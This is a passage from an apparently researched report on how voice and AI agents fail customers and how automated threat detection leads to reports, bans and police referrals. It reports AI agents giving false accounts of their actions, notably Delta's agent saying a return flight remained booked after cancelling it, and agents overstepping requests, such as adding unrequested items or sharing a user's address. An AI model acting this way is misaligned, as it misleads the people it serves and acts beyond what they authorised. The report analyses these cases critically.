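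The 80% figure is encouraging but probably would not hold for changes to an account. In the study, 98% of the errors disrupted the conversation, for example when Alexa gave an irrelevant answer or none. A payment for the wrong amount may not disrupt the conversation, and the simulated callers in the utility test often reported success on calls that had failed.

People noticed errors much more easily than they fixed them. They usually repeated themselves, and the next attempt resolved only about a quarter of the errors. If all the attempts to fix one problem count as a single case, there were 346 problems, and people eventually solved 160 of them (46%). In 108 cases they did not try at all. Alexa started the repair in fewer than 5% of errors, for instance by asking for a missing detail, but those repairs succeeded more often. People showed no clear improvement over four weeks of practice.

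Some attempts to fix a problem made it worse. A man asked whether Alexa remembered what he said to it, and it offered to make a sticky note. He declined and asked again about its memory, and Alexa said it had saved his note. An unwanted note does no harm, but a billing line that also handled a refusal as a request could set up a payment plan the caller had just turned down.

In another case, a woman responded to a ringing reminder by saying she had taken her medicine. Alexa did not recognise this, so she tried "Cancel medicine" to stop the noise, and Alexa prompted her for the date or time of the event to delete. If it had found an entry called "medicine", she might have lost a reminder she relied on. Most failures with reminders occurred when people tried to stop one that was ringing, often with phrases a person would have understood, such as "Thank you" or "I got it".

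Alexa's history is of limited use for finding out what happened. It labelled many of the participants' immediate reactions as audio not intended for Alexa. A customer who objected straight away might later find her objection labelled this way, and a company relying on the same log could conclude that she never objected. The researchers also needed their own recordings to spot many of the times Alexa had failed to listen.

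Halfway through the study, participants also got access to ChatGPT through an Alexa skill. Earlier research had found that older adults preferred to talk to an assistant conversationally, which ChatGPT did better than Alexa. Yet people in only four of the 15 homes used it, mostly on or around the first day. Several found it awkward to open, and this extra step before each conversation evidently put people off despite the general preference for natural conversation. One man found the idea of conversing with a machine "repugnant".

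Many of the errors with the ChatGPT skill came from its connection to Alexa. The skill cut people off while they were still working out what to say, and it did not always end the conversation when they said "No, nothing." One woman blamed herself when the software gave her too little time, saying, "I think I wasn't thinking fast enough."

### Whom people blame for a failed task

Kianzad, Kim and colleagues, in *Accountability-Aware Design of Voice User Interfaces for Home Appliances* (2021), asked whether designers can influence such judgements. They made videos in which a man uses a talking washing machine and his clothes come out dirty. In the simple version of the task he has ordinary laundry with mud on it, and in the complex version a valuable sweater with wine stains. The machine works in one of four ways:

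- With automation, he says what he wants, such as the fastest possible wash, and the machine chooses the programme.
- With recommendation, he describes the clothes and picks one of the machine's suggestions.
- With instruction, the machine also explains its suggestions in detail.
- With command, he states the settings himself and gets no advice.

Fifteen people watched all the videos and ranked the four machines by how accountable each was for the failure. They ranked the command machine as less accountable than the automated one and the one that made recommendations, for both laundry tasks. They also ranked it as less accountable than the machine that gave instructions, but that difference was reliable only for the simple task.

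In the interviews, one participant said that the automated machine should take the most responsibility because it made all the decisions. The command machine ranked last, but this does not mean that people excused it altogether. One of the eight people interviewed considered all four completely accountable.

Kianzad and colleagues go further and suggest that a machine can reduce its share of the blame by justifying its suggestions. Their figures do not support this. Machines with and without explanations were ranked almost the same, and the small difference could easily be chance. The idea rests mainly on the interviews, which were mixed. One participant said that a user who had heard all the consequences in advance should take the blame, but also thought the machine should answer for wasting people's time with long explanations.

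The participants seemed to like the automated machine best, but with only 15 people, the differences in satisfaction were too small to be reliable. In the interviews, some preferred automation for routine washing and detailed instructions for expensive clothes, which is roughly what the earlier cost formula recommends. In an earlier survey by the same team, people said they wanted short exchanges with machines that could decide for themselves, but hesitated to use voice for complicated tasks they could not undo.

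The study also provides little evidence about the effect of voice itself, because the man speaks to the machine in every video. The videos differ in how much he delegates, and people might have ranked four machines with buttons in the same order. Most participants (60%) had already blamed an ordinary washing machine for damaged clothes. They were also judging what happened to someone else's laundry, and people whose own clothes were ruined might be quicker to blame the machine, or themselves.

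Even so, the ranking is a reason to be careful with menus of options on a company's phone line. Suppose Rory reads out two payment plans and the customer picks one that turns out to be too expensive for her. She may blame herself because she made the choice, even if Rory left out a cheaper plan. If she doesn't complain, the utility may never find out that its agent is leaving plans out.

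## Reported cases of requests that went wrong

Some customers complain, and a few do so in public, where a journalist or blogger picks up the story. Such a report can show that a failure is possible on a real company's system, whereas the tests of voice agents used practice accounts. If the customer publishes documents, the report can also show the order in which things went wrong.

Reported cases cannot show how often requests go wrong. Suppose an airline's agent handles a few thousand cancellations in a month and one angry passenger posts about hers. She may be the only person affected, or there may be fifty others who fixed the problem by phone, gave up, or have yet to notice it. The press also prefers clear or funny errors to ones like a payment plan with the wrong number of instalments.

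### The cancelled flight home

On 3 August 2026, Colleen McCarthy, a frequent flyer with Delta Air Lines, posted on X that the airline's new AI agent had cancelled her flight home from Los Angeles after saying that it wouldn't. The travel blog View from the Wing set out the details. She had used air miles to book a round trip from New York and wanted to cancel only the outbound flight. Delta Concierge, an agent in the airline's app that takes typed or spoken requests, replied that it had cancelled the flight to Los Angeles and that "your LAX to JFK flight remains booked".

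The refund confirmation she posted lists both flights. Delta had returned all 32,400 miles and $11.20 in taxes. The confirmation has "null", which programmers use for an empty value, in place of a refund number.

McCarthy wrote that customer service then said it couldn't help and expected her to pay almost twice as much for a one-way ticket home. If she was comparing this with the 32,400 miles for the round trip, the one-way ticket would have cost a little under 65,000 miles.

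The strongest evidence in this case is two documents from Delta, the agent's message and the refund confirmation, which contradict each other. That contradiction doesn't depend on McCarthy's memory or on how clearly she worded her request, which View from the Wing does not quote. Someone could have edited the images, but nothing suggests it. McCarthy's account is the only evidence of what the staff told her.

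The blogger says he is guessing at the cause. An airline can record a round trip as a single ticket with two coupons, one for each flight. To drop one flight and keep the other, it may have to exchange or reissue the ticket. He suspects that Concierge sent a command to cancel the whole ticket, or that Delta's software treated a narrower command as a full cancellation. The language model may then have generated a description of what McCarthy wanted rather than what the system had done.

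Only the record of the tool call, which Delta holds, would show which of these happened. In either case, a readback would probably not have revealed the error, but the agent could have caught it by checking the booking before telling her that the return flight was safe.

Delta's *More control, fewer taps*, the announcement that opened Concierge to all members of its loyalty programme a week later, gives the guess some support. A note under the list of features says that the agent "only supports full-itinerary cancellations". If that limit already applied on 3 August, the agent would have been unable to make the cancellation McCarthy asked for, and it should have told her so and passed her to a member of staff. But Delta may have added the limit, or the note, after her complaint.

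A note in an announcement gives passengers little protection anyway, because few will read it. A preview of the cancellation in the app would have shown McCarthy both flights.

It is harder to say how much the error harmed her. View from the Wing says the high price may have been correct, because turning a round trip into a one-way trip means paying the current price, and a one-way ticket on Delta can cost more than a round trip. If so, she could never have kept the flight home on the original terms. But she learned the new price only after she had lost the seat. If the agent had quoted it first, she could have left the booking alone. Some of the blog's readers disagreed about whether a passenger can drop the outbound flight at all, so an airline can hardly expect an ordinary customer to know.

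The blog's article includes no comment from Delta and doesn't report whether the airline later restored the flight or waived the extra cost. The company's August announcement doesn't mention the case.

### How Delta describes the agent

Concierge began as a way to look things up. According to Delta's *Smarter journeys start here*, a randomly selected group of members could use it from 29 October 2025 to ask about departure times, gates, bags and travel credits, after accepting the terms of use. When Concierge couldn't help, it was supposed to connect them to reservations staff.

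During 2026, Delta expanded its AI assistant to handle cancellations, refund requests and rebooking after disruptions. View from the Wing reported in June that the assistant reached 5% of app users, and that Delta's marketing chief said rebooking and cancellation were "working really well" and planned to reach 100% the following month. The expansion took slightly longer, and AirlineGeeks' *Delta Expands Access to AI Assistant* (2026) dates the announcement to Monday 10 August.

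Delta still labels the agent "beta", meaning unfinished. That warning is reasonable for a tool that looks up gate numbers, which a passenger can check on the board, but much less useful for one that can give up her seat, because she has no equally easy way to notice the mistake.

The airline says that Concierge has supported "thousands of customer interactions" with strong customer satisfaction. It does not say how many cancellations were made or how many of them were wrong. PYMNTS's *Delta AI Assistant Boosts Customer Satisfaction Scores 25 Points During Travel Disruptions* (2026) reported a further claim, from July. The improvement may be real, since a quick answer during a storm is better than an hour on hold. But McCarthy would probably also have reported being satisfied if surveyed straight after the chat, just as the simulated callers reported success on failed calls.

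Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent* reported in December 2026 that Delta was working with Amazon Web Services (AWS) on Greenlight, a service that lets a company set rules its AI agents cannot break. The AWS chief executive, Matt Garman, gave the example of a family of four who must all be put on the same new flight.

Neither company connected Greenlight to McCarthy's case, and it isn't clear that Greenlight would have prevented the error. Software can easily check whether four people are on one flight. It is harder to check that an agent cancels only what the passenger asked it to cancel, because the software may have to rely on the same language model to determine what she asked for. A rule about the agent's final message would be easier to enforce. For example, software could block the agent from telling a passenger that a flight "remains booked" unless the reservation system still lists it.

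### Trying to reach somebody at Delta

A passenger in McCarthy's position needs a person who can look at the booking. Cedar News' *Delta flyer reports two-day struggle for help after airline moves messaging support* (2026), published at the start of November, gives one customer's account of trying to get help after Delta closed its Apple Messages service, which let customers text the airline from an iPhone. When Delta began testing the service in 2019, customers could reach either a live representative or a virtual assistant, according to Fox Business' *Delta testing ability to talk to customers with Messages app*. The customer in the Cedar News report missed notifications in the app, and the chats expired before the customer saw the replies.

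One passenger's story on a minor news site is weak evidence that a large airline changed its policy, so the closure remains unconfirmed. If it did happen, one thing customers lost is a lasting record of their conversations. A text conversation normally stays on the customer's phone, and she can answer it hours later or show it to somebody else. If a chat expires in the company's app, she may have no record of it unless she took screenshots.

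In the same week, Schlappig (2026), in *Delta Emails Diamond Medallion, Forgets To Delete AI Prompt*, described Delta's reply to a customer who had emailed a complaint about its chat representatives. The reply opened with "here's a more polished and professional version with a warm, empathetic tone". Somebody had evidently asked an AI system to improve the wording and pasted in too much of its response. An employee may still have read the complaint, decided what to say and used the software only for the style, but the customer has no way to tell.

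### Acts that nobody requested

McCarthy at least asked for a cancellation. In other reported cases, the system acted although the customer says she asked for nothing.

In *Amazon shopper says Alexa added film beside a camera in their cart*, Nanzo describes a Reddit post by a shopper who had left an instant camera in an Amazon cart without checking out. The shopper then received an email saying that "Alexa added a Fujifilm Instax Mini rainbow film pack to your cart" and describing it as a new edition the shopper hadn't tried. The film was in the cart, though the shopper had not looked at it before and owned no Alexa device.

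Alexa for Shopping also runs in Amazon's app and on its website, so it could have acted without an Alexa device. The reason it acted is less clear. The shopper may have set up an alert and forgotten it, somebody else may use the account, or Amazon may have decided to suggest film by putting it in the cart. The only source for the story is one anonymous post, and Nanzo's article includes no response from Amazon. Another Reddit user described finding haircare products and lotion in their cart, but did not say that Alexa had put them there.

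Nobody had to pay for anything, and the shopper could remove the film. The email was also prompt and apparently accurate. McCarthy, by contrast, had requested a cancellation but received a false report of it. An accurate notice of an unrequested act is still useful, but the customer has to check the cart before every purchase, and someone buying fifteen things for a birthday party could easily miss an extra one.

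American Airlines uses a program called AURA (Automated ReAccommodation) to move passengers to later flights when it predicts they will miss a connection. According to Complex's *Racing to Your Gate?*, which draws on a report by the aviation site Simple Flying, the airline can do this without asking passengers and release their original seats to others. Marc Thiessen, a Washington Post columnist, wrote that he was landing with an hour to spare when he found he was no longer on his connecting flight. Beverly Hallberg, a media consultant, had a similar experience and had to phone the airline's ticket office to fix it. Staff at the airport may be unable to undo the change.

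There is a good case for rebooking people automatically. A passenger who will miss her connection benefits if the airline saves her a seat on the next flight before others ask for one, and she may be unreachable in the air. Passengers whom AURA rebooked correctly also have little reason to post about it, so we can't judge how accurate its predictions are from two complaints. But the airline doesn't have to release the earlier seat when it saves the later one. It could save the later seat as soon as it expects a delay, and release the earlier one only after the passenger has answered a message or failed to reach the gate. It would then sometimes fly with an empty seat, which is presumably why it doesn't want to wait.

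An agent that works for the customer can overstep too. Nanzo's article links to a story about a man who alleged that Meta's Muse had shared his address and accepted a lowball offer. If his account is accurate, he may be able to back out of the price but cannot undo the disclosure of his address.

### An order for 18,000 cups of water

Complex also reports an incident at Taco Bell, which had installed voice agents at more than 500 of its drive-through restaurants. One customer got the system to process an order for 18,000 cups of water. Others recorded the agent repeating itself or misunderstanding them in strange ways. The chain reconsidered how heavily it relied on the technology and increased human intervention.

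The wording suggests that the customer placed the order on purpose, perhaps as a joke. If so, the agent may have recognised every word, identified the right product and sent the command the customer asked for. A test that compares the order with the request would count this as a success, although the agent was wrong to accept a request that no restaurant could sensibly fulfil.

A person at the window would not have taken the order seriously, or would have called a manager. Software needs a simple limit, such as refusing more than, say, 50 of any item without staff approval. Smaller errors are harder to catch this way. If the agent transcribes "two tacos" as "ten tacos", the order is plausible, and a limit low enough to stop it would also hold up orders for a family or an office lunch. It would be better for the agent to ask the customer about an unusual order than to refuse it.

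The incident was also easy to catch, because employees prepare the food and would notice before filling the cups. If software placed an absurd order with a warehouse also run by software, the order might go further before anybody saw it.

| System | Request | What the system did | What the customer was told | How the customer or public found out | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta Concierge | Cancel the outbound flight only | Cancelled and refunded both flights | The return flight remained booked | Refund confirmation | Staff reportedly refused; later outcome unknown |
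| Alexa for Shopping | None, according to the shopper | Put film in the cart | Alexa had added it | Email from Amazon | The shopper could remove it before paying |
| American's AURA | None | Moved two passengers to later flights | Nothing in advance, by their accounts | The passengers noticed that they had lost their seats | In at least one case, after a phone call |
| Taco Bell's voice agent | 18,000 cups of water | Accepted the order | Unknown | The story spread online | Unknown; the chain later relied more on staff |

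### Human agents make these mistakes too

View from the Wing says Concierge is not necessarily worse than Delta's own reservations agents. More than a decade ago, the blog reported that a Delta employee adjusting a passenger's ticket had somehow voided all of it, including her return flight on another airline. The blogger has also seen United agents accidentally cancel later flights while handling a disruption. In July 2026, a Virgin Atlantic agent cancelled a reader's confirmed business-class ticket on LATAM without permission, and the seat did not become available again.

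In *An agent error turns a simple return trip into a costly odyssey*, Elliott describes a similar error at Delta. Robert Kempke and his wife were due to fly home to Cleveland from Greece, starting with a short flight from Thessaloniki to Athens on a smaller airline, Sky Express. They could not check in online because the booking listed Kempke twice and showed an unpaid balance of €185. Sky Express said that Delta had to correct it. A Delta agent cancelled and rebooked the short flight, and the entire return journey collapsed, including the flight home from Athens. The couple paid $435 for new tickets to Athens. Delta promised them a refund but later denied the claim.

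This looks a lot like McCarthy's case, in which somebody also wanted to change one part of a booking and lost another. If experienced employees can do this by accident, the ticketing system is probably partly to blame, and a language model that uses it can make the same mistake. Fixing the system would help customers whether an employee or a language model handles their booking.

These stories do not show that people and software make such errors equally often, because they come from the same kind of source as the reports about AI and have the same gaps. Even reliable average error rates could mislead. In an invented example, 500 of 100,000 cancellation requests are for only part of a trip. Suppose that human agents get 100 of the 100,000 wrong, spread evenly over all kinds of request, and that an AI agent gets 50 wrong, all of them among the 500. The AI agent makes half as many mistakes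 overall, but a passenger who wants to cancel one flight and keep the other faces a 10% chance of an error with it, compared with 0.1% with a human agent. One would expect a tool with only one cancellation command to make errors that cluster in this way.

The blogger also writes that a bad human agent damages one reservation at a time, while a faulty automated process can damage thousands in the same way. For the same reason, a company can correct an automated fault for everyone at once, which it cannot do with thousands of employees who each make their own mistakes. But the company has to find out about the fault first. An employee who sees a return flight vanish from the screen may realise what has happened and tell a supervisor, whereas Concierge reported to McCarthy that all was well.

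View from the Wing cites a Canadian tribunal's ruling that Air Canada was responsible for its chatbot's statements, but most strongly criticises Delta's staff, who reportedly refused to repair what the airline's own system had done. Virgin Atlantic also said at first that it could not fix its agent's mistake, but it later let the passenger buy a replacement ticket at the airline's expense. Delta could have done the same for McCarthy without knowing which part of its software had failed. Its staff would have needed to read the two messages she had posted and to have the authority to spend the money.

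## Remarks that trigger reports, blocks or risk scores

McCarthy knew she had asked Delta for a cancellation, so she had a reason to check the result. Someone whose remarks trigger a background system has made no request and may not know that software is assessing her words. She could be typing to a chatbot, writing an essay on a school laptop or explaining a late payment to a call centre. Her words may still lead to a closed account, a refusal or a police visit.

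### How a remark becomes a decision

A typical system starts with a classifier, a program that sorts text or sound into categories such as "threat" and "no threat". It may respond to particular words, a pattern across many messages or, on a phone call, features of the voice such as pitch and pace. If its score exceeds a threshold, the software either sends the case to a human reviewer or acts at once, for instance by ending the conversation. The institution may then block the account, refuse a service, tell somebody else or drop the matter.

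The safeguards used for requests don't work well for remarks that trigger reports, blocks or risk scores. An agent can check a ticket order by reading it back, because the customer knows what she wants and has reason to correct a mistake. A background engine infers something she may prefer to hide, such as whether she means to hurt someone. Asking her would not settle it, since a person planning an attack would deny it. Her words may also be poor evidence, because "I'm going to kill my brother" could express a real plan or annoyance over a borrowed bicycle.

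### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 conversations contain a real threat. A detector catches 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 real threats | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 other conversations | about 1,000 | about 998,900 |

Only 90 of about 1,090 alerts are correct, or roughly 8%. Harmless conversations are so common that even the detector's tiny error rate produces more false alerts than there are threats. If only ten of the conversations contained a threat, fewer than 1% of the same detector's alerts would be correct.

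A better detector can reduce the number of false alerts. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* describes a program for finding images of child sexual abuse that, in early tests, flagged 48% fewer images while detecting the same number of abusive ones. A similar improvement in the example would nearly halve the reviewers' work, leaving about 570 alerts, but only 90 of them (16%) would be right.

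Human review can do more to screen out false alerts. If reviewers dismiss 95% of the false alerts and keep 80% of the true ones, 72 real threats and 50 harmless conversations remain, so 59% of the remaining alerts are real threats. But the reviewers also dismiss 18 real threats, on top of the ten that the detector missed.

Reviewing alerts also takes a lot of staff time at the scale of a popular chatbot. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If a detector wrongly flagged one in a thousand of them each week, it would produce 900,000 false alerts. At two minutes each, these would take 30,000 hours to review, or a 40-hour week for 750 people. The error rate and review time are invented, but a company with this many users might want software to dismiss many alerts before anybody reads them.

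### A false report against a missed one

In the example, there are about 11 false alerts for every true one. Horvitz's reasoning about when a system should act implies that sending the police to everyone flagged would be worthwhile if a correct visit did more than 11 times as much good as a wrong visit did harm. That condition looks easy to meet when a correct visit might prevent a murder.

But it assumes that every correct visit prevents an attack. If only one in twenty does, there are about 220 false visits for each attack prevented, and officers may start to treat the alerts as routine. A false visit might be an awkward doorstep conversation, or it might involve armed officers and a frightened person who doesn't understand why they have come. Storyboard18's *ChatGPT privacy questioned as OpenAI confirms police access in extreme cases* reports fears that chatbot referrals could enable "swatting",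 in which a false report sends armed police to an innocent person's home. A malicious flatmate would only need her unlocked laptop, because the company can identify the account more easily than the person typing.

People may also stop confiding violent or frightening thoughts if they expect the police to hear of them. Nobody can reliably estimate how often this would happen, but it would leave fewer chances to calm someone down or detect a plan.

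By the same reasoning, a warning on the screen can tolerate many false alerts, while a police visit needs much better evidence.

### When OpenAI tells the police

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes how the company handles ChatGPT users who appear to be planning to harm others. A small team reviews their conversations and can ban accounts. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company "may refer it to law enforcement".

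OpenAI did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, citing privacy. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) contrasted this with a human therapist's duty to report a patient who is a danger to herself. The company's choice is defensible, since a police visit could harm the person it is meant to protect. It may be better to alert a parent or friend, and a false alert then usually does less harm.

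OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published in April 2026, describes the process in more detail. Automated tools, including classifiers and lists of blocked terms, flag an account or conversation. Trained staff then read the surrounding conversation, look for patterns over time, and dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the user. The most serious cases receive a more detailed investigation using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones. The wording on referrals is firmer than in 2025. The company now says it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not spelled out a target, a method and a time.

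American law normally prevents technology companies from sharing private conversations without a judge's permission, according to legal experts cited in The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026). One exception covers emergencies that threaten death or serious physical injury. OpenAI's policy on requests from the authorities (2025) likewise allows it to disclose user data in such an emergency, and the company, rather than a court, decides in good faith whether the emergency exists and whether the data are necessary to prevent the harm.

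### The account that OpenAI banned but did not report

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia. The company banned the account for use in "furtherance of violent activities" and considered alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. OpenAI found no credible or imminent planning and did not contact the police, according to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT was aware of Canadian school shooter's suspicious activities*, which relays an Associated Press report. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, six of them children, and then herself.

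About a dozen employees had debated what to do about the account, and some had urged OpenAI's leaders to warn the authorities, according to the Wall Street Journal, as relayed by UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*. Who made the final decision is in dispute. 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, a lawyer's column, notes that the plaintiffs suing OpenAI say its management overruled a recommendation from the safety team. OpenAI denies that certain executives took part.

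The classifier had therefore flagged the case correctly, and people had reviewed it. If OpenAI made a mistake, it was in deciding how to respond to the alert, and a more accurate classifier would not have prevented it.

CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it avoids over-enforcement because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns. Both reasons still hold after the attack. But OpenAI had only part of the relevant information. Roblox, an online game platform, had also banned an account of Van Rootselaar's, and the police already knew her from contacts over her mental health. A message that looked ambiguous to OpenAI might have looked more alarming to an officer who knew her history.

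This is a good argument for reporting on weaker evidence when the recipient is likely to know more than the sender. But a company that can't tell which ambiguous cases the police could clarify would have to report many of them. It is also unknown whether a report would have prevented the attack eight months later.

OpenAI discovered after the attack that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, so the ban achieved less than intended. Banning a dangerous user shows her that somebody has noticed her, but it doesn't alert anyone who could help or stop her.

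### What changed afterwards

In late February, OpenAI wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that under its revised criteria it would have reported the account. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* lists further promises, including direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Solomon replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised publicly for not alerting the police, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

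The statement that OpenAI would report the account today is less informative than it sounds, because almost any lower threshold would have caught this case. It is harder to know how many harmless people the company would also report to the police under the new criteria. To find out, it would have to apply those criteria to its old cases.

The Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats may help outsiders judge how clear the warning signs were. British Columbia's attorney general said in September that OpenAI had refused to share them with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). In November the company asked a federal court in California to keep them sealed and to dismiss the lawsuits over the shooting, partly arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw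 out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

On 3 December, the judge ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations with narrow redactions, for example of advice on making weapons. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act, an American law on the privacy of electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT. That finding makes it less clear how much the law protects users when a company wants to disclose what they typed.

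The plaintiffs say that OpenAI should have warned the police and that ChatGPT reinforced the attacker's violent thinking. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* that OpenAI says it should not have to meet the standard for psychotherapists, who must warn the authorities of a patient's credible threats. The court has not yet decided who is liable.

### More than 200 referrals, and two arrests

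OpenAI disclosed at the end of October that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. That is roughly one for every 4.5 million weekly users, based on February's figure of 900 million. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

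Outsiders also cannot calculate how many referrals were mistaken. If 80% of 200 referrals concerned a real danger, 40 people were mistakenly referred to the police. If only 8% did, as with the unreviewed alerts in the example, the number would be 184. Human review presumably keeps the true number well below that, but OpenAI has published nothing to confirm this. Its first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, is supposed to include data on how well its safeguards work, but OpenAI has not committed to publishing error rates for referrals.

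OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests for user data from government agencies in the first half of 2026. The periods differ, but OpenAI evidently volunteers information about possible violence far more often than agencies make emergency requests for it.

In a Florida case, OpenAI reported a man to the FBI after he told ChatGPT that he would shoot his former girlfriend if she rejected him and boasted of buying three guns. The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* says that he had also called and texted her repeatedly and sent her photographs of the weapons, so the case against him did not rest on the chat alone. He pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and avoided prison.

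The other case is unresolved. A 36-year-old farmer in Brazil spent 54 days in custody after OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to the Brazilian government. The authorities accuse him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Rijo found that OpenAI had linked to a news report of the farmer's arrest to support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots, although the farmer's lawyer denies his guilt.

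The lawyer also objects that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, that is a serious gap, because the replies could show that he was writing a story with ChatGPT, or that it encouraged him. The judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases called ChatGPT's responses "a central issue". A defendant needs them as much as a plaintiff does, so a company that reports a conversation should preserve both sides of it.

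### What the user learns, and what she can challenge

OpenAI's milder measures probably reach many more people than its police referrals do. In October it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation automatically when a user seems fixated on violence. The company may pause the account after several such endings, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). ChatGPT also estimates from behaviour whether a user is under 18, and an adult it mistakes for a teenager has to prove their age to Persona, a verification company.

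| Consequence | Who or what decides | Who learns of it | How the user can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat ended over apparent fixation on violence | Software | The user, when the chat stops | Unclear |
| Adult moved to the teenagers' version | Age prediction software | The user, at the latest when she meets its limits | Proof of age through Persona |
| Account banned | Trained reviewers, after an automated flag | The user | Appeal to OpenAI |
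| Parents alerted to a teenager's acute distress | Software and trained reviewers | The parents | No specific procedure |
| Referral to the police | Trained reviewers, with experts in difficult cases | The police; OpenAI does not promise to tell the user | No specific procedure, and OpenAI cannot take back what it has told the police |

A user's right of appeal is clearest for a ban, which OpenAI can reverse. If OpenAI refers her to the police, she may first learn of it from an officer. OpenAI has a reason not to warn someone who may be about to attack somebody, but that reason is much weaker once the police have spoken to her and found no danger. OpenAI could then tell her what it had disclosed and let her correct its record. Otherwise, an unfounded suspicion might count as part of a "pattern" the next time its software flags her.

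### An alert at a Florida school

Schools can monitor what pupils write on school devices, so a chatbot query may trigger an alert even if the chatbot's maker does nothing. At a middle school in DeLand, Florida, the monitoring system Gaggle alerted a sheriff's deputy on campus that somebody had asked ChatGPT "How to kill my friend in the middle of class." The deputy arrested a 13-year-old boy, who said he was "just trolling" a friend who had annoyed him. The Western Journal's *Florida Boy, 13, Arrested from School* describes the case, drawing on reports by People magazine and a local television station.

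Gaggle had reported the words correctly, but that didn't establish what they meant. The boy's explanation could be true or a convenient excuse. One arrest also can't show how often such alerts turn out to be about jokes.

A school can find out whether the boy meant it much more easily than a chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users. Its staff know him. Within an hour, they can take him out of class, check his bag, ask his teacher about the quarrel, read what else he typed and call his parents. Removing him from class is reasonable even if he was probably joking, because a missed threat could be fatal and he loses only a lesson. An arrest does more lasting harm, so it should require more evidence than one typed sentence.

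Who receives the alert can affect what happens next. A counsellor who reads a violent sentence may first ask why the pupil wrote it, while a deputy may first consider whether it is a crime. Pupils who know that a deputy reads the alerts might also keep quiet about a friend they are worried about. A school that uses such software should show the pupil and his parents the alert with the surrounding text, tell them who saw it, and let them add an explanation or have the entry removed. Even if a court deals with the criminal charge, it may not correct a note in the school's files that describes him as a threat.

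### A score during a phone call

The same sequence can occur on a telephone call. In the constructed call about the electricity bill, a second program might score the woman for fraud while she talks to Rory. It might raise her score because she hesitates over the account number, her voice shakes, or it picks up a sentence from the crime drama on her television. None of these is good evidence of fraud. She may be worried about money, and a practised fraudster may well sound calmer than she does.

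As with the bank's voice check, most callers the program flags are likely to be genuine customers. If a flag leads to one more identity question, each of them loses half a minute, and the company may prevent losses, some of which would have fallen on customers. If a flag from the same software, with the same accuracy, freezes the account, the company may lock out many genuine customers for every fraudster it stops.

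A refusal is harder to notice than a frozen account. If the program marks the woman as a credit risk and Rory then offers her three instalments instead of six, she has no reason to suspect a score was involved and may think three is the company's standard offer.

Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some details of their checks secret. A list of suspicious phrases would help a thief, as would knowing which identity detail he got wrong. But a utility, for example, can tell a customer that an automated check affected her call, what it led to and how to reach someone who can review it, without disclosing the phrases or the threshold.

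The reviewer should then be able to hear the passage that raised the score and see which action followed. An entry that reads only "high risk" would encourage him to trust the program without checking. The lawyer's column on Tumbler Ridge recommends that companies keep the grounds for such decisions, and the names of those who approved them, in a form that nobody can alter afterwards. On a billing line, for example, the recording would let the reviewer hear that the suspicious sentence came from the television.

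## Who is bound by what an automated agent does

A recording or log can show what an agent did, but not whether the customer has to pay for it. Software owns nothing and can't be held to a promise in court, so rules of attribution link its acts to a person or organisation. Liability, meaning who has to pay or put things right, is a separate question that is usually settled afterwards. A utility may have to accept its agent's act as its own and still owe no compensation, for instance because the customer lost nothing.

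### American rules from 1999

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a 1999 model law that every American state except New York has enacted in some form. Its drafters were thinking of websites and ordering software, but they defined an "electronic agent" broadly, as a program that starts an action or responds to one without a person reviewing it. This definition fits Rory, the voice agent on the utility's billing line, quite well.

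Under section 9, an electronic record counts as a person's if it was that person's act, and the other side can prove this in any manner. The official comment treats an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it. In one of its examples, a company's computer orders goods when stock reaches a set level. The order is the company's, even if no employee saw it.

Under the same section, a correct PIN is only evidence that the customer acted, and the strength of that evidence depends on how reliable the check is. A recognised voice should count in the same way. If a visitor or the television triggered the order, it wasn't the customer's act and she should owe nothing, but she would have to persuade the shop, which holds the recording.

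Under Section 14, two programs can make a contract with each other even if nobody knew what the programs were doing. A person can also make a contract with a program, for example by doing something that she is free not to do and has reason to know will complete the deal. According to the comment, the intention that a contract normally requires comes from the way people program and use the machine.

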